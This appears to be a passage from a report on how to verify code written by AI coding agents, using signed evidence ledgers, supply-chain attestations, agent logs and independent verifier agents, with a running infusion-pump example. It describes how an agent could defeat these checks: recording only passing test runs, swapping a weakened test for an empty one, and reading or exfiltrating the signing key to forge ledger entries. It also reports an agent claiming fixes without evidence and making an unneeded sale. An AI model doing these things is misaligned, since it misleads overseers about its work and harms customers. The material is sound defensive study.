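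Both methods rely on standard cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. A signature is a code computed from a record and a secret key, so nobody without the key can change the record and produce a matching signature. Many systems use a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. HMAC, a simpler method, uses one secret key for both, so anyone able to check a record can also forge one.

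### How Assay ties a claim to code

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that combines the two methods. It starts by building a map of the code:

1. It divides the code into modules, normally one per directory, and hashes the names and contents of each module's files.
2. It reads the import statements, which show which modules use which others.
3. It finds each module's dependency cone, which is the module together with everything it uses, directly or indirectly.
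4. It computes a cone hash for each module.

If module m has its own hash h(m) and imports modules d₁ to dₖ, its cone hash is

cone(m) = H(h(m), cone(d₁), …, cone(dₖ))

where H is the hash function. Modules that import each other in a loop share one cone hash.

A claim in Assay is a statement such as "the tests pass" about one or more modules. Assay runs the test command itself and records the command, a hash of its output, the number of tests that ran and the exit code, which is zero if the program finished successfully. It also records who made the claim and the current cone hash of each module the claim covers. If the command fails, Assay keeps the record and marks the claim as failed. An agent could still run the tests outside Assay first and record only a run that passes.

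To check later whether the claim still applies, Assay recomputes the cone hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. If any hash differs, the claim is stale, and nobody can approve it until someone reruns the command. This is stricter than a suspect link, which a reviewer can often clear without new evidence.

### One edit and four claims

Suppose the pump's software has four modules. The `dose` module checks doses and the `alarm` module sounds the alarm. Both import `settings`, which holds the pump's configuration. The `log` module writes to the log and imports nothing. The agent records a passing test run for each module and then edits `settings`. The table shows what happens to each claim if the tool ties it to the module's own hash, its cone hash, or a hash of the whole repository.

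| Claim that tests pass for | Own hash | Cone hash | Repository hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `settings` | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| `dose` | Fresh, wrongly | Stale | Stale |
| `alarm` | Fresh, wrongly | Stale | Stale |
| `log` | Fresh | Fresh | Stale, needlessly |

Tiwari and colleagues prove that, with the cone hash, a claim becomes stale if any module in its cone changes (soundness) and stays fresh if none does (minimality). Soundness holds because a changed module gets a new hash, which changes the cone hash of every module that imports it directly or indirectly, including the module in the claim. Minimality holds because the same inputs always give the same hash. Assay can therefore list the claims an edit will void before anyone makes the edit.

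Minimality doesn't mean that every recheck is worth doing. As with suspect links, renaming a variable in `settings` would void the same three claims as changing the dose units.

Both results assume that the map of dependencies is complete. Assay uses a full parser for Python but simple text patterns for other languages, and it can miss a module that the program chooses while running. If `alarm` loaded `settings` by name at run time instead of importing it, the map would not connect them, and the claim about `alarm` would stay fresh after the edit. Tiwari and colleagues recommend reporting how many of a project's real dependencies the map contains, but they do not report this for the projects they tested.

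Code doesn't import the tests that check it, so if T11 is in a separate test directory, weakening it would not void an earlier claim about `alarm`. Assay would require a new passing run for the test directory, but the weakened test would pass easily.

### What the gate checks

Assay assigns each proposed merge one of four levels of required evidence. The lowest level requires tests to pass for the modules that changed, and the second requires them to pass for every module whose cone hash changed. The third adds a style check, a scan for passwords left in the code, and a reviewer who tries to find fault with the change. The highest also requires a person's approval.

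The level depends on how many modules the change affects and on the highest risk score among them. A module's score is

risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the past 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, number of modules that import it / 10)

The pump's `dose` module, with two recent commits and no importers, would score only 0.05, although a fault there could cause an overdose. The formula measures how often code changes and how widely other code uses it, not how much harm a fault could do. A team writing safety-critical software would have to set its own levels, which Assay allows.

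The gate then goes through the evidence:

- **Coverage:** every module that needs a claim has one.
- **Freshness:** the recorded cone hashes match the current code.
- **Exit code:** the command succeeded.
- **Plausibility:** the command looks like a real test program for that language, and it produced output.
- **Test count:** no fewer tests ran than in earlier evidence, unless a person approved the drop.
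- **Review:** someone other than whoever made the claim accepted it.
- **Signatures:** every line in the record of claims and verdicts, which Assay calls the ledger, has a valid signature.

No language model takes part in the gate's decision, so an agent can't get past the gate by persuasion. But the gate relies on reviewers, who may be agents themselves. A reviewer can object to a claim, and whoever made the claim must answer the objection before the next verdict. Anyone who disputes an objection has to name a concrete harm that the requested change would cause, and after three objections a person decides.

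An agent could easily get around the test count by deleting T11 and adding an empty test in its place, which would keep the total at 12. Tiwari and colleagues suggest recording the identity of each test, which would expose that swap but not an edit that weakens a test without changing its name.

### What the experiments measured

In one experiment, Tiwari and colleagues gave each module in five public projects one claim, picked four modules at random to edit, and repeated this 100 times for each project. A repository hash would have required rechecking every claim every time. The other two did better:

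| Project | Modules | Claims to recheck, cone hash | Claims to recheck, own hash | Necessary rechecks missed by own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

The saving depends on the project's structure. FastAPI consists mostly of small example modules that use one central package, so a random edit rarely affects much else. An edit to the central package would void the claims on 177 of the 195 modules, and hashing each module's own code would reveal only one of them. Developers also edit that package more than any other, with 38 commits in 90 days, so the average share of claims voided per edit in real use is probably well above 7.9%.

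The experiment can't measure how often the cone hash misses a necessary recheck, because Tiwari and colleagues took the list of necessary rechecks from Assay's own map of dependencies. The cone hash therefore missed none by construction. If the map lacked a dependency, a recheck missed for that reason would not have counted as an error.

The other experiment tested the gate on a 12-file Python project. Scripts acted out 12 scenarios, and the gate passed the three honest ones and blocked the nine adversarial ones. In four of those it blocked, the evidence was missing, was older than the edit, left out modules that depended on the changed code, or recorded a failing test run. In two others, the script approved its own claim or forged ledger entries, and in another, a reviewer rejected the claim.

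The remaining two got past a careless reviewer. In one, the script ran a fake test command, which failed the plausibility check. In the other, it broke the code and substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault. The other tests really passed, but the gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run.

No language model took part in either experiment. Tiwari and colleagues designed both the gate's checks and the scenarios that tested them, and they say others should try to break it. Blocking nine out of nine shows that each check works as intended, but not how many false claims would get through if a capable agent were looking for a gap. None of the scenarios involved a test that had always been too weak. When the researchers used Assay on one real change to a private application, they found two faults in its rules about required evidence, which they have since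 fixed.

### Where the signing key is

Assay signs its ledger with HMAC and reads the key from an environment variable or a file that version control ignores. An agent with ordinary access to the command line could probably read the key from either place and then sign anything. Tiwari and colleagues recommend that only the process that carries out the agent's commands hold the key, but Assay does not enforce this.

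Hiding the key from the agent's own commands may not be enough, because the tests run code the agent wrote. If they run in the same environment as the key, that code could copy the key into a file for the agent to read later.

A signature on each line can't show that someone has deleted a whole line, such as the earlier run with the higher test count, although the project's version history might. The signatures also don't cover the thresholds for Assay's four levels, which are in a separate file in the repository, so a team has to protect that file as well.

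### Signed records in the software supply chain

Security engineers met the same problem before agents wrote much code. Attackers had tampered with programs in the software supply chain, the series of steps between the source code and the user's computer. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) introduced a framework for signing a record of each step. Version 1.2 of a related set of guidelines, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025), is still current. It added a track for managing source code to the existing track for building software.

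| System | Who signs | What the record covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Whoever carries out each step | The files used and produced, and the step's result | Whether the project requires the right steps |
| SLSA, build track | The build platform | Which source and process produced a file | Whether the source code is any good |
| SLSA, source track | The source control system | Who changed the code, when, and under which enforced rules | Whether the reviewers understood the change |

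With in-toto, the project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one and how files should pass between them. Each person or program that performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files and results such as a test program's exit code. Before installing the software, the user's computer checks that the right party signed each record and that each step used exactly the files the previous one produced.

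A plan for the pump could require the release step to use the same files as the test step. This requirement is the same as Azarang's artifact condition and would also block D4.

Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated that their three deployments of in-toto could have addressed 83% to 100% of past supply-chain attacks. They assumed that the attackers did not have the signing keys, although in-toto still gives some protection if an attacker steals one. Those past attacks involved tampering with the process, whereas D1 and D3 would be in the pump even if everyone followed the plan. The in-toto specification lets the project's owner choose the steps, so the owner may leave out code review.

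According to in-toto's *Security Audit '23* (2023), the only high-severity problem an outside audit found was that a tampered file could take over the computer of whoever performed the next step, and so corrupt what that party signed. A test written by an agent could do the same to a program that runs the test and signs the result. The preferred remedy was to keep signing strictly separate from any work on untrusted files. in-toto's *Specifications* lists version 1.0 of the main specification as stable. The project develops a newer format for signed statements separately, and GitLab reproduces release notes for version 1.2.0 of that format.

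SLSA requires that separation at level 3, the highest in its build track. The environment that runs the developer's build steps must have no access to the signing key. The build platform has to generate or verify the record itself, so an agent that controlled the build script still could not sign a false account of the build. This gives attackers a reason to target the platform, and SLSA's Build Environment track is meant to make the platform verifiable too.

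Two cases in SLSA's documentation show what a build record can and cannot detect. An attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file on the download site of the company Codecov, and a build record would have shown that the file did not come from the expected source. SpySheriff was sold as protection against spyware but was itself malicious. A build record would not have revealed this, because the company intended to release exactly what it built. An agent's unsupported claim about its own code is closer to the SpySheriff case, even if the agent made an honest mistake.

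Level 4 of the source track in SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to agree to every change, and a trusted person has to be human. If an agent submits a change under its own account, two people must review it. If it works through a developer's account, the developer may count as one of the two without having read the code. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates libraries, provided that no single person can alter the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows whatever instructions it finds in a project would have trouble meeting that condition.

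Under the source track, if a project claims that it tests every change before accepting it, the source control system has to enforce this continuously. If someone disables the check for an afternoon, the project can make the claim only for changes after the check is turned back on.

### Logs from the software that runs the agent

Ullrich and colleagues note that programs such as Claude Code and OpenHands can already record an agent's trajectory, the log of what it did. This log doesn't depend on the agent's report, but it often includes the model's written reasoning as well as its tool calls. Reviewers should treat the two differently, because the software records the tool calls directly but only copies the reasoning, which may be an incomplete or wrong account of why the agent acted.

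In one project, agents were translating more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. If the new program behaved differently from the old one, a reviewer could check the log to see whether the agent had looked up the relevant old code. If it had, the agent might have misread the code or translated it badly, and the reviewer might not be able to tell which from the log alone. Ullrich and colleagues present this use of the log as a research proposal and have not measured how well it works.

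*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) used 456 recorded runs of an agent handling customer service for a phone company to measure what can be learned from logs. In 181 runs, the agent ended by saying it had fixed the fault, but in 123 of those the log contained no successful diagnostic test after the agent's last change. This is the same problem as D4, and a simple program found it by checking the order of events.

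In another run, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. The sale broke none of the written rules Huang had checked, but according to the log, the agent had no reason to make it.

Huang's program flagged 117 runs for an unsupported claim or sale, and 71 of them passed the benchmark's outcome check, so some of those claims may have been true. But the benchmark can be too lenient: it gave full marks to a run in which the agent restored a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended, because it checked only that the agent had handed the customer over to a person. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

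Huang's combined checks found no problem in 49 runs. Huang warns that this is not evidence that the agent behaved properly in those runs, because each check looks for only one kind of failure.

The log doesn't record every fact about a run. If two runs produce the same log but a claim is true of only one of them, any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both and be wrong about one. Suppose T11 tests the pump's alarm with a simulated speaker. The log would be the same whether or not the real speaker worked, so someone has to listen to the pump to check that the alarm sounds.

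A system can also use the log while the agent is still working. In a replay, Huang applied a rule that blocks any attempt to restore a line after a record shows that its contract has ended, and the rule rejected all 30 recorded violations. For the pump, a similar rule could block a release until a test has run since the last edit. This would stop D4 but could not make the agent write a better test.

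### Linking each change to a failed test

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) stores part of this history alongside the code. When a test fails and the agent changes the program in response, TraceCoder links each changed piece of code to that test and to the text of the failure. It never overwrites old entries, and it keeps deleted code with the failure that led to the deletion. A reviewer can select a line and see which failures led to changes in it.

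The failure text comes directly from the program that ran the test, so the model cannot rephrase it. The other parts of the record are less independent, because the coding model writes the explanation of each repair and a language model also writes the tests. Some of those tests expected the wrong output. One asked for the first zero Fibonacci numbers and expected 0, when a correct program should print nothing. A record could accurately link a change to such a test even if the change made the program worse.

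Alssadi and colleagues tried TraceCoder on 30 small programming tasks. With the better of two combinations of models, 30% of the pieces of code had a repair record on average. They treat code with no record as right the first time, but it could equally be code that no test had properly checked. The pump's alarm would have no repair record, since T11 has never failed.

### The pump's records

D4 is the defect these methods handle best. Assay would have tied the agent's test run for R1 to the `dose` module as it was at the time. The later edit gives the module a new cone hash, so the claim becomes stale and the gate blocks the release until someone reruns the tests. If the edit reversed the comparison, the tests for R1 would then fail.

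D1 would get through with valid signatures, because T11 runs on the current code, exits with zero and keeps the test count at 12. The signed record would be accurate, but the time limit would still be untested.

D2 depends on how the two pump configurations differ. If they differ in the `settings` module, the `alarm` module would have a different cone hash in each configuration, and the hash for the 1.3-second measurement would not match the delivered pump's. If the pumps run the same code on different hardware, the hashes would be identical and the claim would stay fresh. A log of the measurement could still expose the mistake if it identified the pump and someone checked it.

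D3 would also pass, because T12 tests the `log` module and that module works. But Assay's map contains a clue, since no path leads from `dose` to `log`. A team could add a rule that `log` must be in the cone of `dose`. That rule would fail at first, but it would pass as soon as the agent made `dose` import `log` for any purpose, even if the pump still didn't record refused doses.

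## Evidence made by someone other than the agent that built the software

A signed record can prove that T11 passed on the current code, but the agent that wrote the alarm also wrote T11 and may have made the same mistake in both. Safety standards guard against this in human teams by requiring someone else to do part of the checking.

### What independence means in safety-critical work

DO-178C requires independence for some of its objectives. The person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code can't be the person who wrote it, and the team must document the separation. More dangerous software has more of these objectives. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aircraft software, publishes one set of counts, and others count three fewer at every level:

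| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence (Rapita Systems) | Needing independence (other counts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 2 |

A colleague who shares the author's manager and deadline could satisfy this rule. IEEE 1012, a verification standard whose current edition came out in 2025, goes further and distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA's *SWE-141*, another entry in the agency's software handbook, requires all three for the agency's most important projects, including human spaceflight and any project costing more than $1 billion. The verifying organization also can't belong to a company associated with the developer. Separate funding matters because, as the National Academies warn, tight deadlines and budgets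 can lead managers to cut independent checks when they should be adding more.

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents:

| Independence | For a human verifier | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Took no part in developing the software | Doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use another model |
| Managerial | Has a separate chain of command and chooses its own methods and schedule | The builder's control loop can't start, configure or stop it |
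| Financial | Has a separate budget | Its goal doesn't depend on the builder's success |

When a coding agent starts a second agent to review its work, the review fails the managerial test because the first agent writes the instructions and can stop the review. It may also fail the technical test if the instructions include the first agent's reasons for thinking the code is correct.

### When a tool replaces a human check

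When the verifier is a program, its users also need to know whether it is good enough. Aviation handles this through tool qualification. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), developers must qualify a tool under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, before relying on its output without fully checking it by hand.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that looks for mathematical proofs about programs, describes what qualifying a tool involves. The developer has to state what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, plan how to verify it, set up a process for reporting and fixing its errors, and make sure everyone uses the qualified version. A new release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

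Several of these requirements would be hard to meet with a language model. Someone would have to specify which faults it should find, then measure how often it finds them. The results could vary from run to run, so one successful trial would prove little. The provider may also update or withdraw the model, and a new prompt could change its behavior as much as a new version could.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, applied the same principle to AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference. EASA said an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't explain how to qualify a language model.

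This distinction is a reason to prefer verifiers that write tests over those that only give a verdict. A person can read a test and compare it with the requirement, but to confirm a verdict of "no faults found" they would have to repeat the search. Reading the tests can't fully replace qualification, though, because a reviewer can approve every test without noticing that one is missing.

Regulators and standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025 and released a draft of its next guidance paper for comment in June 2026. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) notes that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists a joint European and American aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as planned for the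 end of 2026. In its roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA tells the industry to treat AI as a tool, not a human, and to assign responsibility clearly. Under that approach, a second model's approval wouldn't relieve anyone of responsibility for the release.

### A contract approved before the code exists

Sion and April call their list of what must be demonstrated a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it states guarantees that a test could disprove and the evidence that would support them. It also records questions the specification leaves open. An agent may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before coding starts. For R2, the pump's contract could say:

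- **Guarantee:** the alarm sounds within 2 seconds of a blocked line, at every delivery rate.
- **Evidence:** a timed test on the delivered pump. The test must fail if someone adds a delay that breaks the limit.
- **Open question:** does the limit apply when the battery is low?

The contract resembles the claims in an assurance case. Its length grows with the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person may still be able to read it when the program is too large to review.

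The verification then has four steps:

1. A verifier in a fresh session receives the specification, the contract and the program's interface, but not its code. It writes tests, which nobody may change afterwards.
2. The verifier gets read-only access to the code and adds more tests. Some of these target mutants that its earlier tests missed.
3. If a test fails, the builder sees the input, the program's response and the guarantee it violated. It doesn't see the test itself.
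4. The builder fixes the program or disputes the result, and the verifier's tests run again.

Hiding the tests makes it harder for the builder to write code that passes only those tests. The verifier isn't allowed to repair the program, because it would then be checking its own work. At the end, a report lists each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and a person decides whether to release the software.

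### What a fresh verifier found

Sion and April tested the verification steps, but not the contract or the final report. Their verifiers worked directly from the specification.

The experiment used three small Python services with ten requirements each. The first handled documents and payments, the second room bookings, and the third equipment loans. The researchers wrote the first, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two. Each service had a correct reference program and a set of seeded faults, 46 across the three services. Each fault was one small edit that left the reference program passing a few basic tests but failing a larger hidden set.

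Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers in fresh sessions, using either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then wrote separate tests. The researchers ran every set of tests on the faulty programs and counted how many faults each set detected, ignoring tests that also failed on the correct program.

| Who wrote the tests | What they had seen | Seeded faults detected |
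|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% |
| Fresh Claude session | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh Claude session | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Fresh Claude session | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |
| Fresh GPT-5.5 session | Specification first, then code | 85.1% |

The best verifier missed about a third as many faults as the builder. The researchers had registered a statistical test of this difference before the experiment. They compared the verifier's tests with the builder's on each fault. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on 1, and the 34 ties were left out. If each were equally likely to do better on any of the remaining 12 faults, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 26/4,096, or about 0.6%.

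Most of the faults the builder missed involved a subtle rule that it had implemented correctly but hadn't tested. The document service, for example, has to recognize a repeated payment request even if the user has logged out and back in. The builder's program did this in every run. But its tests never detected a seeded fault that tied the request to the login session instead of the user, or a second fault of this kind. The two-phase Claude verifier detected these two faults in 6 of 10 attempts.

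Such a gap matters even though the program is correct, because a later edit could introduce the fault and the builder's tests would still pass.

The fresh verifier also found gaps in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the document service's specification, including whether an empty payment identifier is valid. The two-phase Claude verifier asked about the identifier in all five runs, while the builder and the verifier that received both the code and the specification never did. Any program has to handle an empty identifier somehow, so a verifier that has seen the code may accept its behavior without asking whether it is correct.

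The headline result calls for caution because all of the third-party evidence comes from the booking service. On the equipment service, the builder and every Claude verifier detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The fresh verifier also used about 126,000 extra tokens (the units in which models read and write text) and saw mutants that its tests had missed. A builder given the same resources to improve its own tests might have closed some of the gap, but the study didn't try this. The verifier that saw only the specification had no mutants, which suggests that the mutants don't explain the whole difference.

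### A gate that blocked correct programs

The experiment also measured what would happen if failing any of the verifier's tests blocked a release. All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so any block would have been a mistake. With the two-phase Claude verifier, this rule would have blocked 14 of them.

Much of this came from a fault in the researchers' test software. Some tests are meant to run repeatedly with different inputs, but the software called them without any input, so they failed on every program. This affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. After they fixed the fault, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 programs.

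Only about 0.7% of the verifier's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough for a strict gate to block a correct program. If a set has 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. The gate would therefore block about half of all correct programs.

Blocking a correct program is safe but wasteful, and people may start to ignore a gate that does it too often. Letting the builder object helps. In one run, the builder worked out that the tests were failing because the software had called them without their inputs, and it left its correct code alone. No program became incorrect because of a bad test. A person can probably settle the matter faster if the builder's objection appears next to the failed test.

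Sion and April couldn't measure the more important number, how many faulty releases the gate would stop, because the builder delivered no faulty programs. The 95.4% comes from small faults that people and models had planted, and an agent's own faults may be harder to find, especially if the verifier would make the same mistakes.

### Programs that fail together

Suppose an agent misreads 50 of a large system's 1,000 requirements. A verifier that misreads requirements just as often, but independently, will misread only two or three of those 50, and good tests could expose the rest. If the verifier shares half of the agent's misreadings, 25 will pass unnoticed.

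Engineers faced the same issue with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who later criticized assurance cases, tested whether they do.

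Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss their work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time.

But when they failed, they often failed together. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which version i fails, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

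P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), the chance that no version fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates in the experiment, this would happen on about 126 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other because they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

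The experiment used mostly inexperienced programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the amount of correlation may differ in industry. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method could be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence, not that it was useless.

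### Whether different models make different mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

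That is nearly four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents are more independent than students, because the ratio also depends on the number of programs and how often each one fails.

The two studies disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had carefully revised the same specification before using it, thought none of the common faults in their study came from ambiguity. If ambiguity causes agents' errors, a better specification could help more than another model.

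Using several programs still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times in the million tests, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied twelve models on 224 programming problems. They measured how much of the benefit of independence voting actually delivers:

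effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

A value of 1 means the programs do as well as independent ones would, and 0 means voting adds nothing. Groups of five programs scored 0.44, with average reliability rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups from a single model scored below 0.3, so mixing models helped, though it delivered less than half of the possible gain. The choice of programming language or prompt mattered much less.

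Models also make the same mistakes on tasks other than coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to benchmark questions and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The models tested are old, but if the pattern holds, replacing both the builder and the verifier with more accurate models would reduce errors while making the remaining errors more likely to match.

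These results seem to conflict with those of Sion and April, whose GPT-5.5 verifier did no better than the builder's own tests. In their second registered test, the Claude verifier did better on 13 faults and GPT-5.5 on none, with 33 ties (p = 0.0005 after adjusting for the two tests). GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task, or may have done less work, since it used only a little over half as many tokens as Claude. Because the study used one model from each provider, it can't separate the effect of skill from that of provider.

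The experiment also did little to test the main advantage of using a second provider. A different model is most useful when the builder has misunderstood the specification and a copy of the builder would misunderstand it in the same way. In this experiment, the builder understood every requirement that the hidden tests covered. Its own tests were incomplete, but a fresh session of the same model filled most of the gaps.

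A team that can use only one verifier should probably choose the one that finds the most planted faults, regardless of who makes it. If misreading a requirement could injure someone, a verifier from another provider or a human reviewer is worth adding.

### Who checks the verifier

A wrong test usually fails on a correct program, so the builder can object and someone can investigate, but a missing test causes no disagreement. A rule against approving one's own claim, like the one in Assay, doesn't help with missing tests, since two sessions of the same model can count as two reviewers and overlook the same thing.

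One way to look for missing tests is to plant faults that the verifier doesn't know about and count how many it finds. This would also provide some of the evidence that tool qualification requires. Even if a verifier found all 46 of 46 randomly chosen faults, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, because a verifier that misses 6.3% of faults has a 5% chance of finding all 46 (0.937⁴⁶ ≈ 0.05). The planted faults would have to resemble the ones agents make.

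More testing can't remove this doubt for life-critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the extremely low failure rates such software needs, or that separately written versions fail independently at those rates. An organization that uses two models therefore shouldn't multiply their error rates and present the result as a safety figure.

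The blocked programs show that the software running the tests also needs checking. Sion and April recommend that it reject a test it can't run, rather than report a failure. Silently skipping such tests and reporting a pass would have been worse, because it would have let faulty programs through and given builders no reason to complain.

### What is left for a person to approve

Neither independent tests nor a traceability matrix can show that the requirements are right. DO-178C has the same limit. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the standard's implicit argument as an assurance case and found that the argument depends on system requirements that other people develop outside the standard. If those requirements are bad, a developer who follows DO-178C may implement them correctly and still produce dangerous software.

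Sion and April propose that a person approve the contract at the start and decide at the end whether to release the software. Approving the contract means judging whether it describes what the users need. At release, the person has to decide whether to accept what nobody verified, such as how the program behaves under conditions that the tests couldn't reproduce. The report deliberately gives no overall trust score.

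This should take much less time than reading all the code, but it may not be easier. An engineer approving the pump's contract has to notice that it doesn't cover a low battery, which requires knowing about pumps. A tired reviewer could approve a well-written contract as readily as the Nimrod team accepted its safety case. Sion and April say a study with real users is still needed to find out whether their reports improve release decisions.

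### The pump's tests, written from the requirements

A verifier given only R2 and the pump's interface would probably expose D1. Because R2 includes a time of 2 seconds, the natural test blocks the line, starts a timer and checks when the alarm sounds. The verifier could still leave out the timer, but it would have no existing test to copy and no code that might lead it to check only whether the alarm sounds.

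Withholding the code from the verifier would help even more with D3. The pump's agent had written a logging function, so it tested that function. A verifier that hadn't seen the code would have to test the pump from the outside. It would request a dose above the limit, look for the refusal in the log, and find no entry.

The timed test would also replace the 1.3 seconds from the wrong pump with a new measurement, which would resolve D2 if the test ran on the delivered configuration. If the test software was connected to pump B, the verifier would repeat the agent's mistake. Running the tests after the agent's last edit would resolve D4, and a record tied to the code could confirm that order.

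The verifier might also ask whether the 2 seconds in R2 start when the line is blocked or when the pump detects high pressure. Someone would have to answer before the code was written, and the answer would close the gap in the alarm's assurance case. But no verifier working from R2 could tell whether the 2-second limit was wrong. Only a person who knew what the hospital wanted could catch that, ideally when approving the contract.
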